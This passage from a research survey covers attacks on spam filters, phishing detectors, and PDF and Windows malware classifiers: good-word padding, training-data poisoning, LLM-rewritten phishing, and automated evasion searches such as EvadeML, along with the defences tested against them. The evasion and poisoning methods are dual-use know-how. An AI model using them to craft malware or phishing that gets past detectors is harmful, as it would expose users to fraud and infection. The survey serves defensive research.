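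Before retraining, the attacks cut the amount of blocked spam by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining, they cut it by at most 0.15%, and in the other cases the filters blocked slightly more spam than before the attacks. The retrained maximum entropy filter did just as well as naive Bayes.

This is the best early evidence for narrow retraining, but the experiment favoured the defender. The altered messages arrived already labelled as spam. Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies that worked best on the test messages. Most importantly, the attacker could not respond to the retrained filter. The spam in the test half used words from the same lists of 1,000 as the spam used for retraining, whereas a real spammer could have queried the new filter and built a new list. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that they assumed "(and hope!)" that filters could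 retrain faster than spammers could find new words. In the repeated game of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer could respond, and the game never reached a stable outcome.

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, came to a similar view of retraining. They sorted 36,674 messages by date into eleven batches, trained filters on each batch and tested them on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in the test batches. The share of spam that three standard filters caught dropped from about 98% to between 50% and 57%. Half of the spam was unaltered, so most of the altered messages got through.

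Adding ten good words to half of the training spam raised the share caught by logistic regression, the same type of filter as maximum entropy, by about a third. When 30 or more were added, good words in a spam made the filters more likely to block it. But Jorgensen and colleagues pointed out that this works only if new spam contains the same good words as the training spam. All the good words in their experiments came from one list of 1,000.

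### Changing what the filter measures

Their own defence sorted the words of each message into three groups, typical of spam, neutral, and typical of legitimate mail, and blocked the message if any one group looked like spam. Good words added by a spammer all end up in the legitimate group, where they can't offset the incriminating words in the spam group. With 500 good words added, the filter still caught 92.7% of the spam, down from 96.3%, even though its training included no altered messages. The designers didn't need to know which words spammers were using at the time, only that spammers find it easier to add words than to remove them.

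A more extreme design ignored legitimate words and scored only words typical of spam, which made it close to a monotone classifier. Adding legitimate words to a message had no effect on this filter, but it caught at most 72% of spam. Legitimate words carry a lot of evidence, and the filter discarded it for every message.

Jorgensen and colleagues also tested a second attack on an earlier version of their filter, which cut each message in half and scored the halves separately because spammers usually put their good words at the beginning or the end. This version caught 67% of the spam when the 500 good words came at the end, and 51% when the researchers spread them through the text. Spreading the words had no extra effect on the three-group version, which doesn't depend on where the words are. The three-group version did worse when the attacker knew every feature the filter used and added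 all of its good words to every spam. It then caught 74% of the spam, with many false positives, while the standard filters caught less than 6%. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all of the filters beaten under that attack, though they thought real spammers would not know so much.

POPFile had gone through a similar change by hand. According to Graham-Cumming, it did poorly against spam at first, even though its learning method was sound. He then wrote code to recognise spammers' tricks, such as a disguised spelling of a suspicious word, and passed each trick to the filter as if it were a word. With these additions, POPFile's accuracy rose to over 99.8%, although its naive Bayes classifier was unmodified.

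Attackers can also exploit how a filter counts words. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) showed that because POPFile counted every repetition of a word, one common word repeated many times could outweigh the rest of the message. In their example, the word was barely more typical of legitimate mail than of spam, and each occurrence lowered the log-odds of spam by only about 0.14. A thousand occurrences lowered the log-odds by 143, far more than the original spam's score of 8.7. They estimated that a randomly chosen common word would work 50% to 80% of the time.

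Retraining made this worse, because each time the user corrected the filter's mistake, the filter added a thousand spam occurrences to the count of a harmless word. After three such corrections, POPFile blocked a genuine message that it had previously passed with near certainty. All the fixes Guillion and Graham-Cumming proposed changed the filter's design, by capping how often a word counts within one message or by ignoring common and near-neutral words.

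In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008) complained that machine learning had turned into a "cat and mouse game between spammers and filter authors", which he and his colleagues thought they had escaped by using statistical filters. He proposed that the filter learn how to break a message into features, as well as how to weigh them.

### Poisoning the training data

The POPFile corrections are an example of poisoning. Writers of the time often used "Bayesian poisoning" for any padding with innocent words, including padding meant only to get one spam delivered, which is evasion. The same message can do both, since a padded spam may get past the filter and then change its weights if the user reports it.

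Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tested the second effect on the Ling-Spam collection. They added about 100 words to every spam, drawn at random from the 1,000 most common English words, and trained a naive Bayes filter on the result. The filter then caught all of the spam, but the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 85% to 67%. It blocked about 235 of the 2,412 legitimate messages, up from about 87. When the filter ignored the least informative words, the share was higher both before the attack (94%) and after it (84%).

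Nelson and colleagues made the best-known study of this kind, against SpamBayes. Its scoring rule begins with a raw score for each word w:

P(w) = share of spam containing w / (share of spam containing w + share of legitimate mail containing w)

A word that occurs only in spam scores 1, and one that occurs only in legitimate mail scores 0. Since a rare word may owe its score to chance, SpamBayes pulls it towards a default value x:

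f(w) = [ s · x + N(w) · P(w) ] / [ s + N(w) ]

where N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word and s sets how strong the pull is. To score a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and combines them in two statistical tests. One result, H, is near 1 if the words as a group point to spam. The other, S, is near 1 if they point to legitimate mail. The final score is (1 + H − S) / 2, so a message with strong evidence on both sides ends up near 0.5, in the "unsure" range.

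Suppose a word occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate training messages and in none of 5,000 spams, giving it a raw score of 0. An attacker sends 101 messages containing the word, and the filter's owner correctly labels them as spam and trains on them. The word now occurs in 2% of spam and 0.4% of legitimate mail, which raises its raw score to 0.83. In SpamBayes, a word's score doesn't depend on which other words appear with it, so the attacker can raise the scores of tens of thousands of words at once.

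Nelson and colleagues tested a dictionary attack, in which each message contained either an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, including slang and misspellings. The attacker could write the body of each message but not its headers, and the filter's owner always labelled the messages as spam. Adding 101 Usenet attack messages (about 1% of the total) to 10,000 ordinary training messages made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

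The 1% refers to the number of messages, and the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all of the original mail combined, and the dictionary attack contained 7 times as many. At 1%, either attack would still have contained more than three times as many. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that a defender who checked message length would have noticed, but they thought attackers could adapt to such checks.

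Their focused attack was smaller and harder to spot. The attacker tries to get one particular message blocked by sending spam containing words that message is likely to include. They tested this on 20 target messages, adding 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target, the filter classified 60% of the targets differently. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. Partial guesses worked because the spam scores of the guessed words rose sharply, while those of the other words in the target fell only slightly.

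### Two defences against poisoning

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each message before learning from it. Their "Reject On Negative Impact" defence trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains another on the same 20 plus the candidate, and compares how well the two classify 50 further messages. It repeats this five times with different samples and discards the candidate if it does too much damage. Each dictionary-attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between these values rejected every attack message and none of the 120 ordinary spams.

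The defence can be used without knowing who sent a message or why, but it relies on harmful messages making the filter less accurate on mail the defender already has. The focused attack instead makes the filter misclassify one message that hasn't arrived yet, and the defence failed to distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A dictionary attack with far fewer words per message might also do too little damage to be detected, but Nelson and colleagues had not yet tested many variations of the attack.

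Their other defence kept the poisoned messages in the training data and changed the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail. The filter's owner trains on half of the mail and uses the other half to choose thresholds that separate the two. SpamBayes then never marked a legitimate message as spam, and only a moderate share of legitimate messages became "unsure". But nearly all of the spam also became "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail, so the user would have to sort most of the spam by hand.

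### The dispute over whether poisoning happened

People who ran filters were not very worried. In his 2006 review, Graham-Cumming noted that opinions on poisoning tended to depend on what people sold. Graham and a company that sold a Bayesian filter said it didn't work, while Postini and Cloudmark, which had other kinds of filter, said it did. Graham-Cumming went through the published experiments and added an attack of his own, flooding a filter with spams that each contained one made-up word to dilute the scores of real spam words. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spams delivered. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

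Five months later, he and Guillion published an attack on POPFile that needed only three messages, so "impractical" was too strong as a general verdict. "Defeatable" was more accurate, since capping the count would have stopped the attack.

In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) responded to the study by Nelson and colleagues. He had co-authored the 2004 poisoning experiment, and wrote that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He wondered how big the attack messages had to be, and suggested limiting how many words a filter learns from any one message. He still thought the rejection defence might be worth building.

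Stern and colleagues had already explained why spammers might not use their attack. It made filters block more legitimate mail, but also more spam, so a spammer gained nothing from it directly. It could help spammers only if so many users gave up on their filters that spam in general got through. That would require all the most active spammers to cooperate, and any one of them could do better by leaving the padding out while the others kept using it. Stern and colleagues compared this to the prisoner's dilemma. Filters with a long history of clean mail would also take a long time to corrupt.

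A company's experience from the same year supports the same conclusion. Blosser and Josephsen (2004), in *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter*, described more than a year of running a single shared filter for over 2,000 accounts at an alliance of American hospitals. They saw many attempts to get past the filter with poisoning, disguised words and very short spams, but none had a significant effect. They estimated that the filter blocked 98% to 99% of spam. Users reported only two business messages that the filter itself had wrongly blocked. One administrator spent about four hours a week maintaining it, working through the 15 to 20 distinct messages a day that users forwarded as spam.

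Blosser and Josephsen could count only the errors that people noticed and reported. An administrator checked what their filter learned, and they planned to reconsider whether to keep rejecting spam openly, since spammers can learn from rejections.

None of this rules out the focused attack. If a company poisoned a customer's filter to suppress a few rival bids, a filter author like Mason would see no trace of it. The company's motive would also differ from an ordinary spammer's, so the argument about cooperation among spammers wouldn't apply. The practitioners were probably right about mass poisoning in their own time, though Google later reported attempts to poison Gmail's filter.

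### Spam and phishing rewritten by language models

A list of unrelated good words at the bottom of a message is easy to recognise. Lowd and Meek noted in 2005 that an attacker could hide it by having a language model turn the words into sentences. Large language models can now rewrite the entire message, adding innocent words and removing incriminating ones. Most recent experiments concern phishing, in which a message tries to trick the reader into giving up a password or money. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that phishing messages written by a language model were closer to legitimate mail in wording and context than older phishing messages were.

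*Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) tested commercial filters on phishing messages rephrased by a language model. On a set of 1,200 messages, Gmail's filter was 96.8% accurate when the phishing messages were in their original form, 94.3% after the model had rephrased them, and 88% when the model also had examples to work from. The number of phishing messages the filter missed rose from 11 to 41 to 117. Accuracy understates the drop in detection because half of the messages were legitimate and didn't change.

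A newer experiment found almost no drop. *CyberCane* (2026) trained several detectors on phishing written by people and tested them on other types of phishing written by language models, with thresholds set to allow about 1% false positives. As a control, it also tested them on unfamiliar types written by people.

| Detector | Caught, written by people | Caught, written by language models |
|---|---|---|
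| Logistic regression on words | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Logistic regression on text embeddings | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| Comparison with known phishing and legitimate mail | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Word comparison with known phishing only | 44.0% | 27.2% |

The first of these detectors is closely related to Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter and performed adequately without a model of the attacker. Text embeddings, which represent a message by its meaning more than its exact words, were barely any better. The only detector that did badly looked for wording similar to known phishing and had no legitimate mail for comparison. A rewritten phishing message still has to contain a request, and a detector trained on both phishing and legitimate mail can apparently detect it.

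The two results don't necessarily conflict. The language models in the *CyberCane* test wrote phishing in their own style, and nobody adjusted the messages to get past these particular detectors. In another test, the detectors struggled to stay within their false-positive limit, and *CyberCane* traced this to changes in the legitimate mail. In that case, ordinary concept drift did more harm than the switch from human to machine authors.

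Attackers still do far more damage when they work against a specific detector. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), one attack, guided by queries, changed between 5% and 20% of the words in a message. It cut the accuracy of five detectors from between 47% and 89% to between 8% and 27%. The researchers also tried cleaning up the text before scoring it, for example by correcting spellings and rejoining split words. With this clean-up, the detectors correctly classified between 39% and 78% of messages altered by another attack. Like Graham-Cumming's invented words for POPFile, the clean-up depends on someone first working out which tricks attackers use.

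There is less evidence on how well retraining works against rewritten messages, and the closest comes from research on text messages. In *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a large language model fine-tuned on labelled examples reached 98.7% accuracy on ordinary data, with both error rates below 2%, but other classifiers that did well on such data have failed against fairly simple evasion. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which adversarial training made classifiers more robust to spam altered in ways a reader wouldn't notice, but the test used only types of alteration that the classifiers had been trained on.

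The defender had the same advantage in Lowd and Meek's 2005 experiment. Since then, changing the wording of spam has become easier for attackers. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of queries to replace a list of good words that had stopped working, whereas a language model can word every message differently before any filter has seen the previous one.

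## Laboratory attacks on PDF malware classifiers

A spammer can reword a whole message, but someone who hides malware in a PDF has to leave enough of the file unchanged for the attack to run. Most of the malicious PDFs in these experiments contain a script that exploits a flaw in the PDF reader.

Most of the research concerns two detectors, PDFrate and Hidost. Smutz and Stavrou built PDFrate and ran it as an online service. Šrndić and Laskov built Hidost to resist evasion.

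### What PDFrate and Hidost measure

PDFrate searches the raw bytes of a file for patterns and computes 202 features from them. These include the file's size, the length of the author's name, and how often certain keywords appear, such as those that mark fonts, pages and scripts. A random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of files, then scores the file by the share of trees that classify it as malicious. Smutz and Stavrou trained one version on 10,000 files from Contagio, a public archive of malicious and harmless PDFs. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives that version's accuracy as 99%, with 0.2% false positives.

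Hidost represents a PDF as a tree of linked objects and classifies it by which paths the tree contains. One path leads from the root to the document's pages, and another may lead to a script that runs when the document opens. Hidost's features are the 6,087 paths that occurred in at least 1,000 of 658,763 PDFs. Each feature is 1 if the file has that path and 0 if it doesn't, and a support vector machine computes a score from these features. Hidost's accuracy was 99.8%, with a false positive rate below 0.06%.

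A detector and a PDF reader can parse the same file differently. A PDF reader starts at the end of the file, where it finds the location of an index, and uses the index to jump to each object. PDFrate reads straight through and ignores the index. The PDF reader therefore skips text that the index doesn't mention, but that text still changes PDFrate's counts. A PDF reader also unpacks compressed objects, whose contents PDFrate's patterns can't match.

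Hidost parses a file much as a PDF reader does, but PDF readers open many malformed files that parsers can't handle, and malware is often malformed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran six common parsers on about 65,000 PDFs in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*. Each parser failed on between 238 and 5,971 of them, and Poppler, which Hidost uses, failed on 632.

### An attack on the live PDFrate service

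In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate as it ran online. They started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, which should have made evasion harder. PDFrate's documentation described 135 of its 202 features. They could alter 68 of these by adding text that PDF readers skip, though 33 of the 68 could only be increased. They left the malicious part of each file unchanged, and a separate analysis service confirmed that every altered file was still malicious.

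Šrndić and Laskov used two methods. In a mimicry attack, the attacker copies the feature values of a harmless file as far as possible. They imitated 30 harmless files for each malicious one and kept the version that did best against a detector they had trained themselves. In the other method, the attacker trains a substitute detector and changes the features in whatever direction lowers the file's score fastest, while staying close to the values of real harmless files. They sent PDFrate only the finished files, so they got no feedback from it during the attack.

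Before the attack, 97 of the 100 files scored 100%. The table gives the lowest median score that either method achieved at each level of knowledge.

| What the attacker knew | Median score after the attack |
|---|---|
| Features | 34% |
| Features and learning method | 37% |
| Features and training files | 29% |
| Features, learning method and training files | 28% |

The score is higher in the second row because the attacker who knew the learning method attacked a random forest. A random forest's score changes in jumps, so there was no gradient to follow and only mimicry was possible. With mimicry alone, the median score fell from 42% for an attacker who knew only the features to 28% for one who knew everything. If PDFrate had blocked files scoring above 50%, at least three-quarters of the altered files would have passed in every case except mimicry with knowledge of the features alone.

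Knowing more than the features helped attackers surprisingly little. The substitute detector in the first row was trained on a different collection of files and was only 61% accurate on Contagio, but it was good enough to guide the attack. The calculated changes didn't have to be realistic either. The target size for one file was −426,760 bytes. The program made each change as far as it could, and the resulting files were usually close enough to their targets to evade detection.

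### A defence that fitted one attack

Smutz and Stavrou had expected evasion. They imagined an attacker who sets PDFrate's most important features to random values typical of harmless files. As a simple form of adversarial training, they altered some of the malicious training examples in the same way.

Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that the defence stopped the attack it was meant for, but the detector's accuracy fell below 10% against their mimicry attack. When they instead added mimicry examples to the training data, the detector resisted mimicry.

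Šrndić and Laskov also found that the attack Smutz and Stavrou had prepared for hardly worked on real files. Smutz and Stavrou had simulated it by changing feature values rather than the PDFs themselves. When Šrndić and Laskov tried to build PDFs with those values, they could alter only five of the ten most important features, and each change disturbed other features. Smutz and Stavrou's defence therefore modelled an attacker who could make changes that are impossible in a real file.

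### Hidost's claim of resistance

Hidost's designers tested their detector against an attacker who adds content to make a malicious file resemble a harmless one, which they called the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack". Hidost missed 28 of 5,000 malicious files before the attack and 30 after it. The designers suggested that an attacker could not easily work out how the classifier combined the paths.

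*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) tested both detectors with an automated search called EvadeML. The program makes 48 copies of a malicious file and randomly deletes, inserts or replaces objects in each, taking new objects from harmless PDFs. It gets each copy's score from the detector and opens the copy in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, to check whether it still tries to contact the same internet addresses as the original. The program discards copies that don't, keeps the most promising of the rest and alters them again, for up to 20 rounds. It also reuses sequences of edits that worked on earlier files.

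Xu and colleagues attacked Hidost and Mimicus, a copy of PDFrate that Šrndić and Laskov had built from its 135 documented features. They chose 500 files that both detectors recognised as malicious and that reliably showed malicious behaviour in the sandbox. The search found versions of all 500 that got past each detector. On one desktop computer, it took about six days for Mimicus and two for Hidost.

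Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) reported in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that a bug in EvadeML had been giving Hidost the wrong features, so the original result slightly overstated how easily Hidost could be evaded. After the fix, the search still succeeded on 84% of 100 test files against the 2013 version of Hidost, which Xu and colleagues had used, and on 98% against a later version with 961 features, so Hidost was still not resistant to evasion. The bug may also explain why Hidost had recognised only 502 of 1,384 malicious files in the experiment before any attack.

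The attacker the designers imagined was too weak in two ways. First, it could only add content, because they assumed that removing anything would probably break the malware. EvadeML tried removals and kept the ones that did no damage. Second, the imagined attacker used one fixed strategy, whereas EvadeML could try many and learn from the scores. Of the 2,859 evasive files EvadeML produced against Hidost, 2,098 involved removing something. The other 761 only had features added, so even an attacker limited to additions could have succeeded with a better search. These counts come from the run with the bug, so they are only a rough guide.

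Xu and colleagues also looked at which features had changed, and found that for one file the most influential feature in PDFrate was the number of fonts. Most malicious PDFs have no fonts because they contain no text, while harmless PDFs almost always have some. Malware doesn't depend on having no fonts, so an attacker can add them freely. Inserting a single page was enough to disguise 155 of the 500 files from PDFrate. Xu and colleagues doubted that removing the weak features would help, since nearly all the features of both detectors were weak in this way.

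### Attacking with only the final verdict

EvadeML needs the detector's score, and Xu and colleagues thought that hiding the score might make their method infeasible. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, Dang and colleagues (2017) showed that an attacker can evade a detector without seeing its score. Their method requires only knowing whether the detector accepts a file and whether the file is still malicious.

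The program applies a long series of random edits and counts how many it takes to break the malware and how many to get the file accepted. For one file, the malware broke after 42 edits on average and Hidost accepted the file after 60. Most series therefore break the malware before the detector accepts the file. The program runs 20 series and compares them by the gap between the two counts, which it uses in place of the score. It picks the series in which acceptance came closest to happening first and starts new series from a point partway along them. After a few rounds, it finds a series in which the detector accepts the file while the malware still works.

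This got all 500 files past both detectors. Against Hidost it took about five minutes per file on ten machines.

Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter and allowed the attacker about 2,500 queries per file. When they lowered PDFrate's threshold from 0.5 to 0.45, the attack still worked on every file. At 0.40 it worked on 68%, and at 0.35 on 35%. EvadeML, which used the detector's scores, worked on 26% at 0.35. Against a stricter Hidost, Dang's attack, which used only the detector's verdicts, worked on 62% of files and EvadeML on 50%. Dang and colleagues suspected that their method did better because it also used information on how close each file was to losing its malicious behavior.

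One proposed defense is for a detector to store submitted files and look for long series of similar ones, since most of the successful attacks took hundreds of queries. This would help an online service, but not a product that an attacker can install and test in private.

### Disagreement among the trees

In 2016 Smutz and Stavrou proposed another defence for PDFrate, based on how its trees vote. The detector gives a verdict only if nearly all the trees agree, and otherwise reports that it is uncertain. The trees rely on different features, so an attacker who changes only some features will probably change the votes of some trees but not others. Unlike their earlier defence, this one doesn't require defenders to predict which attack will be used.

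The other studies suggest that it would catch many altered files. Ordinary files mostly score close to 0 or 1, and Smutz and Stavrou found that moving the threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 made little difference to accuracy. The files that Šrndić and Laskov altered had median scores between 0.28 and 0.42, which means the trees' votes were split. EvadeML stops as soon as a file scores below 0.5, so many of its files would probably fall in the uncertain range too.

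An attacker who knows about the defence can keep altering a file until most of the trees vote "harmless". The stricter thresholds of Dang and colleagues give an idea of how much harder this is. A detector that blocked every file scoring above 0.35 would still have let through disguised versions of about a third of their files. Someone also has to deal with the uncertain files, as with the "unsure" mail in SpamBayes.

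### Features the attacker cannot change

Tong and colleagues asked whether a defender can train on simulated attacks in feature space, which are quick to compute, and still be protected against attacks that use real files. They used the retraining loop that Li and colleagues had developed for spam filters. In one version, EvadeML altered 40 malicious files to produce working PDFs for retraining. In the other, a simulated attacker changed only the feature values.

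They then added a constraint: the simulated attacker could not alter conserved features, the ones the malware needs, such as the path to the script that runs when the document opens. If m is the list of features of the original malicious file and x the altered list, the simulated attacker solves

minimise f(x) + λ Σ (xᵢ − mᵢ)², subject to xᵢ = mᵢ for every conserved feature i

Here f is the detector's score and λ weights the penalty for the attacker's changes. Without the constraint, the simulated attacker can "evade" the detector by deleting the exploit, and the defender then trains on examples that no longer represent malware.

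The table shows the share of 100 new malicious files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

| Detector | No defence | Retrained on working files | Retrained on altered numbers | Altered numbers, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, 2013 version | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost, later version | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFrate | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |
| PDFrate with yes/no features | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

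Training on altered numbers was enough to protect PDFrate but not Hidost, and holding the conserved features fixed closed most or all of the gap. Surprisingly, as the last row shows, recording only whether something occurs, instead of how often, made PDFrate immune to EvadeML without any retraining, much as capping word counts would have protected POPFile. PDFrate was still vulnerable to a stronger form of mimicry.

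The 2013 version of Hidost had only eight conserved features, the later version had seven, and PDFrate had four. Ordinary statistical methods did not reliably find them. When Tong and colleagues used one to pick the eight most useful features for Hidost, only three were conserved. A feature can separate malicious from harmless files well because malware authors are lazy, and a feature that malware needs may also be common in harmless files. The researchers therefore wrote a separate program to find the conserved features.

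A detector that used only the eight conserved features stopped EvadeML every time but was poor overall. It missed 11% of ordinary malware at a 4% false positive rate, while blocking every PDF with JavaScript missed 14% at the same false positive rate. The conserved features were more useful for constraining the simulated attacker than as a detector's only features.

Retraining on EvadeML's files protected mainly against EvadeML, although it looks like the best defence in the table for the 2013 version of Hidost. When Tong and colleagues tried an attack that uses a neural network to decide which features to add, the detectors retrained on EvadeML's files stopped none of the altered examples in most cases, while those trained with conserved features fixed stopped all of them. In another test, the researchers disguised the keywords that PDFrate's conserved features depend on. A detector using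 only those features then caught nothing, but one trained on altered numbers with those features fixed still caught 98%, because it had also learned to use other evidence.

The hardest attack to stop was reverse mimicry, in which the attacker starts with a harmless PDF and inserts a malicious script. Hidost's designers had it record only common paths. Some of the scripts were on other paths, so retraining could not help Hidost detect them.

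### Training with provable limits

Retraining on altered malware can also make a detector block too many harmless files. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier attempt on the Contagio files that raised the false positive rate to as much as 85%. Tong and colleagues saw no increase that severe, but they added altered versions of only 40 files. If the simulated attacker can change a malicious file without limit, the altered file may have almost the same features as a harmless one, and the detector learns to block both.

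Chen and colleagues therefore limited the attacker to certain changes and trained a neural network to withstand all of them. They used the same type of features as Hidost and divided the document tree into the 42 branches directly under its root. One rule was that inserting anything into a single branch must not make a malicious file pass. The branch that holds the pages has 1,195 possible paths, which gives 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations, far too many to test one by one.

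Instead, they calculated a bound on the worst case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple additive detector scores a file 1.0 above the threshold, and that a branch has three missing paths with weights of −0.4, +0.2 and −0.3. Inserting paths there can lower the score by at most 0.7, so the file stays above the threshold for all eight combinations. In a neural network, the calculation passes a range of possible values through each layer. The result is somewhat too pessimistic, but if even the worst value counts as malicious, no attack within the limit can succeed. Training minimises the network's ordinary error plus this worst-case error.

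The table shows the false positive rate and the share of malicious test files for which Chen and colleagues proved that the detector would resist evasion.

| Neural network | False positives | Insertion in one branch | Deletion in one branch | Deletion in two branches | Insertion anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.07% | 0% | 90.3% | 49.8% | 0% |
| Trained on one-branch changes | 0.56% | 91.9% | 99.7% | 85.3% | 0% |
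| Also trained on insertion anywhere | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 89.0% |

Accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.95% with ordinary training to 99.74% for the first network and 99.15% for the second. The false positive rates of 0.07% and 0.56% are more informative, since they would mean about 700 and 5,600 false alarms per million harmless files. These are rough estimates, because the test set had only 2,698 harmless files, of which the first network blocked two and the second 15.

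The proofs do not cover an attacker who goes beyond the limits. Chen and colleagues ran an improved version of EvadeML against the network trained on one-branch changes, and every file eventually evaded detection. This took up to 475 feature changes, compared with 133 for the ordinary network. They then designed attacks for each defence. A monotone classifier, in which adding content can never help the attacker, failed completely once the search could move the exploit to another place in the file. The network that had also trained on insertion anywhere still caught 44% of the files after three weeks of attack.

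None of the limits covered reverse mimicry, because they applied to changes made to a malicious file and this attack starts from a harmless one. The ordinary network and the network trained on one-branch changes caught none of the 250 reverse-mimicry files. The network trained on insertions anywhere in the file caught 50.8%, and the monotone classifier caught 48.8%.

### A retest on newer files

All these experiments used Contagio, whose malicious files are old. The 500 that Xu and colleagues selected exploit two flaws in Adobe's PDF reader that were catalogued in 2007 and 2009. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the defended detectors of Tong and Chen, trained them on Contagio, and tested them on a later collection of about 21,000 malicious PDFs and 24,000 harmless ones, including bills, books and interactive forms.

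They also built their own detector. It translates each object in a PDF into short standard lines, similar to program instructions, and a language model turns these lines into numbers. A second network then examines how the objects refer to one another. They first trained the language model on unlabelled PDFs, either from Contagio alone or from both Contagio and the newer collection.

| Detector | False positives, Contagio | False positives, newer files | Malware caught, newer files |
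|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1.9% | 25.3% | 97.0% |
| Tong and colleagues | 5.0% | 12.6% | 97.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, language model trained on Contagio | 0.1% | 8.6% | 97.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, language model trained on both | 0.07% | 4.8% | 98.1% |

None of the detectors missed much of the newer malware, but harmless files that didn't look like the ones in Contagio caused false alarms, even though no attacker was involved. A detector that blocks one harmless PDF in four is useless in an office, and even a 4.8% false-alarm rate is far too high. Training a detector to flag anything an attacker might produce seems to make it flag unfamiliar harmless documents as well.

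Liu and colleagues' best detector caught every file in a reverse mimicry test, while the rebuilt detectors of Tong and Chen caught somewhat more than half. But its language model had been trained partly on the newer test collection, without the labels. When the language model was trained on Contagio alone, the detector caught only 42% of the reverse mimicry files. The improvement therefore depended on training the language model on a wide range of PDFs, and a defender would have to keep collecting new ones as documents change.

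Reverse mimicry was also the only attack tested on working files. The other attacks changed the links between objects or the numbers that represented them, without producing a working PDF. Liu and colleagues did not try a search like EvadeML, which edits real files and uses the detector's output to choose the next edits.

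## Laboratory attacks on Windows malware classifiers, and attempts to harden them

A Windows program has even more places for harmless additions than a PDF. When Windows starts a program, it reads certain header fields, follows them to the code and data it needs, and ignores much of the rest. An attacker can therefore change what surrounds the malicious code without changing the code itself. Researchers have tested such changes mainly on two public detectors, EMBER and MalConv. EMBER uses measurements that people designed, while MalConv is a neural network that reads raw bytes.

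### EMBER and MalConv

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) released data on 1.1 million Windows files, the software that extracted the data from the files, and a trained detector. The name EMBER now refers to all three.

The measurements fall into eight groups. For five of them, the software parses the file according to the Windows format and records general facts (such as the file's size), its header fields, the functions it imports from Windows and other libraries, the functions it offers to other programs, and the properties of its sections. The other three treat the file as plain bytes and cover how often each byte value occurs, how random different stretches of the file look, and what readable text it contains. There is no fixed list of function names, so the software assigns each imported function to one of 1,024 slots and records which slots the file fills. Together, the eight groups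 produce 2,381 numbers, which *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), a survey of attacks on Windows detectors, described as the state of the art in traditional feature design. The detector is a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports that the original detector caught more than 98.2% of malware with a false positive rate below 1%, and about 93% with a rate below 0.1%. These figures overstate the detector's performance. Anderson and Roth called their own dataset relatively "easy" because they counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products flagged it and as harmless only if none did.

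In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) built MalConv, a neural network that learns from a file's raw bytes, partly so that developers would not have to revise hand-designed features whenever malware authors changed their methods. The same byte can be part of a letter, an instruction or an image, so the network first turns each byte into a short list of learned numbers. It then scans up to two megabytes of the file in blocks of 500 bytes, using 128 pattern detectors, and keeps only each detector's strongest response anywhere in the file. They ignored position because the parts of a Windows file can come in almost any order.

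A network that learns its own features may learn ones that have little to do with whether a file is malicious. Raff and colleagues knew of detectors that had learned to recognise Microsoft's files rather than harmless files in general, because the harmless training files came from a fresh installation of Windows. They trained MalConv on 400,000 files from an antivirus company to avoid this. Even so, *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) warned that MalConv might rely on accidental differences between the headers of malicious and harmless files. EMBER's untuned decision trees outperformed MalConv in Anderson and Roth's comparison.

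### Harmless content and automated search

Attackers can add content to parts of the header that Windows keeps only for compatibility, to gaps between sections, to new sections that the program never uses, or to the end of the file. MalConv is especially vulnerable because it ignores where bytes appear in the file, so bytes after the end of the program can count as much as its code.

EMBER's score changes in jumps, like PDFrate's, so an attacker has no gradient to follow and has to search. One approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries edits, is rewarded when the detector accepts the file, and learns which edits to try. Gym-malware (2018), which pioneered this approach, got between 10% and 24% of its test files past a detector, depending on the malware collection. This was only about two percentage points better than choosing edits at random.

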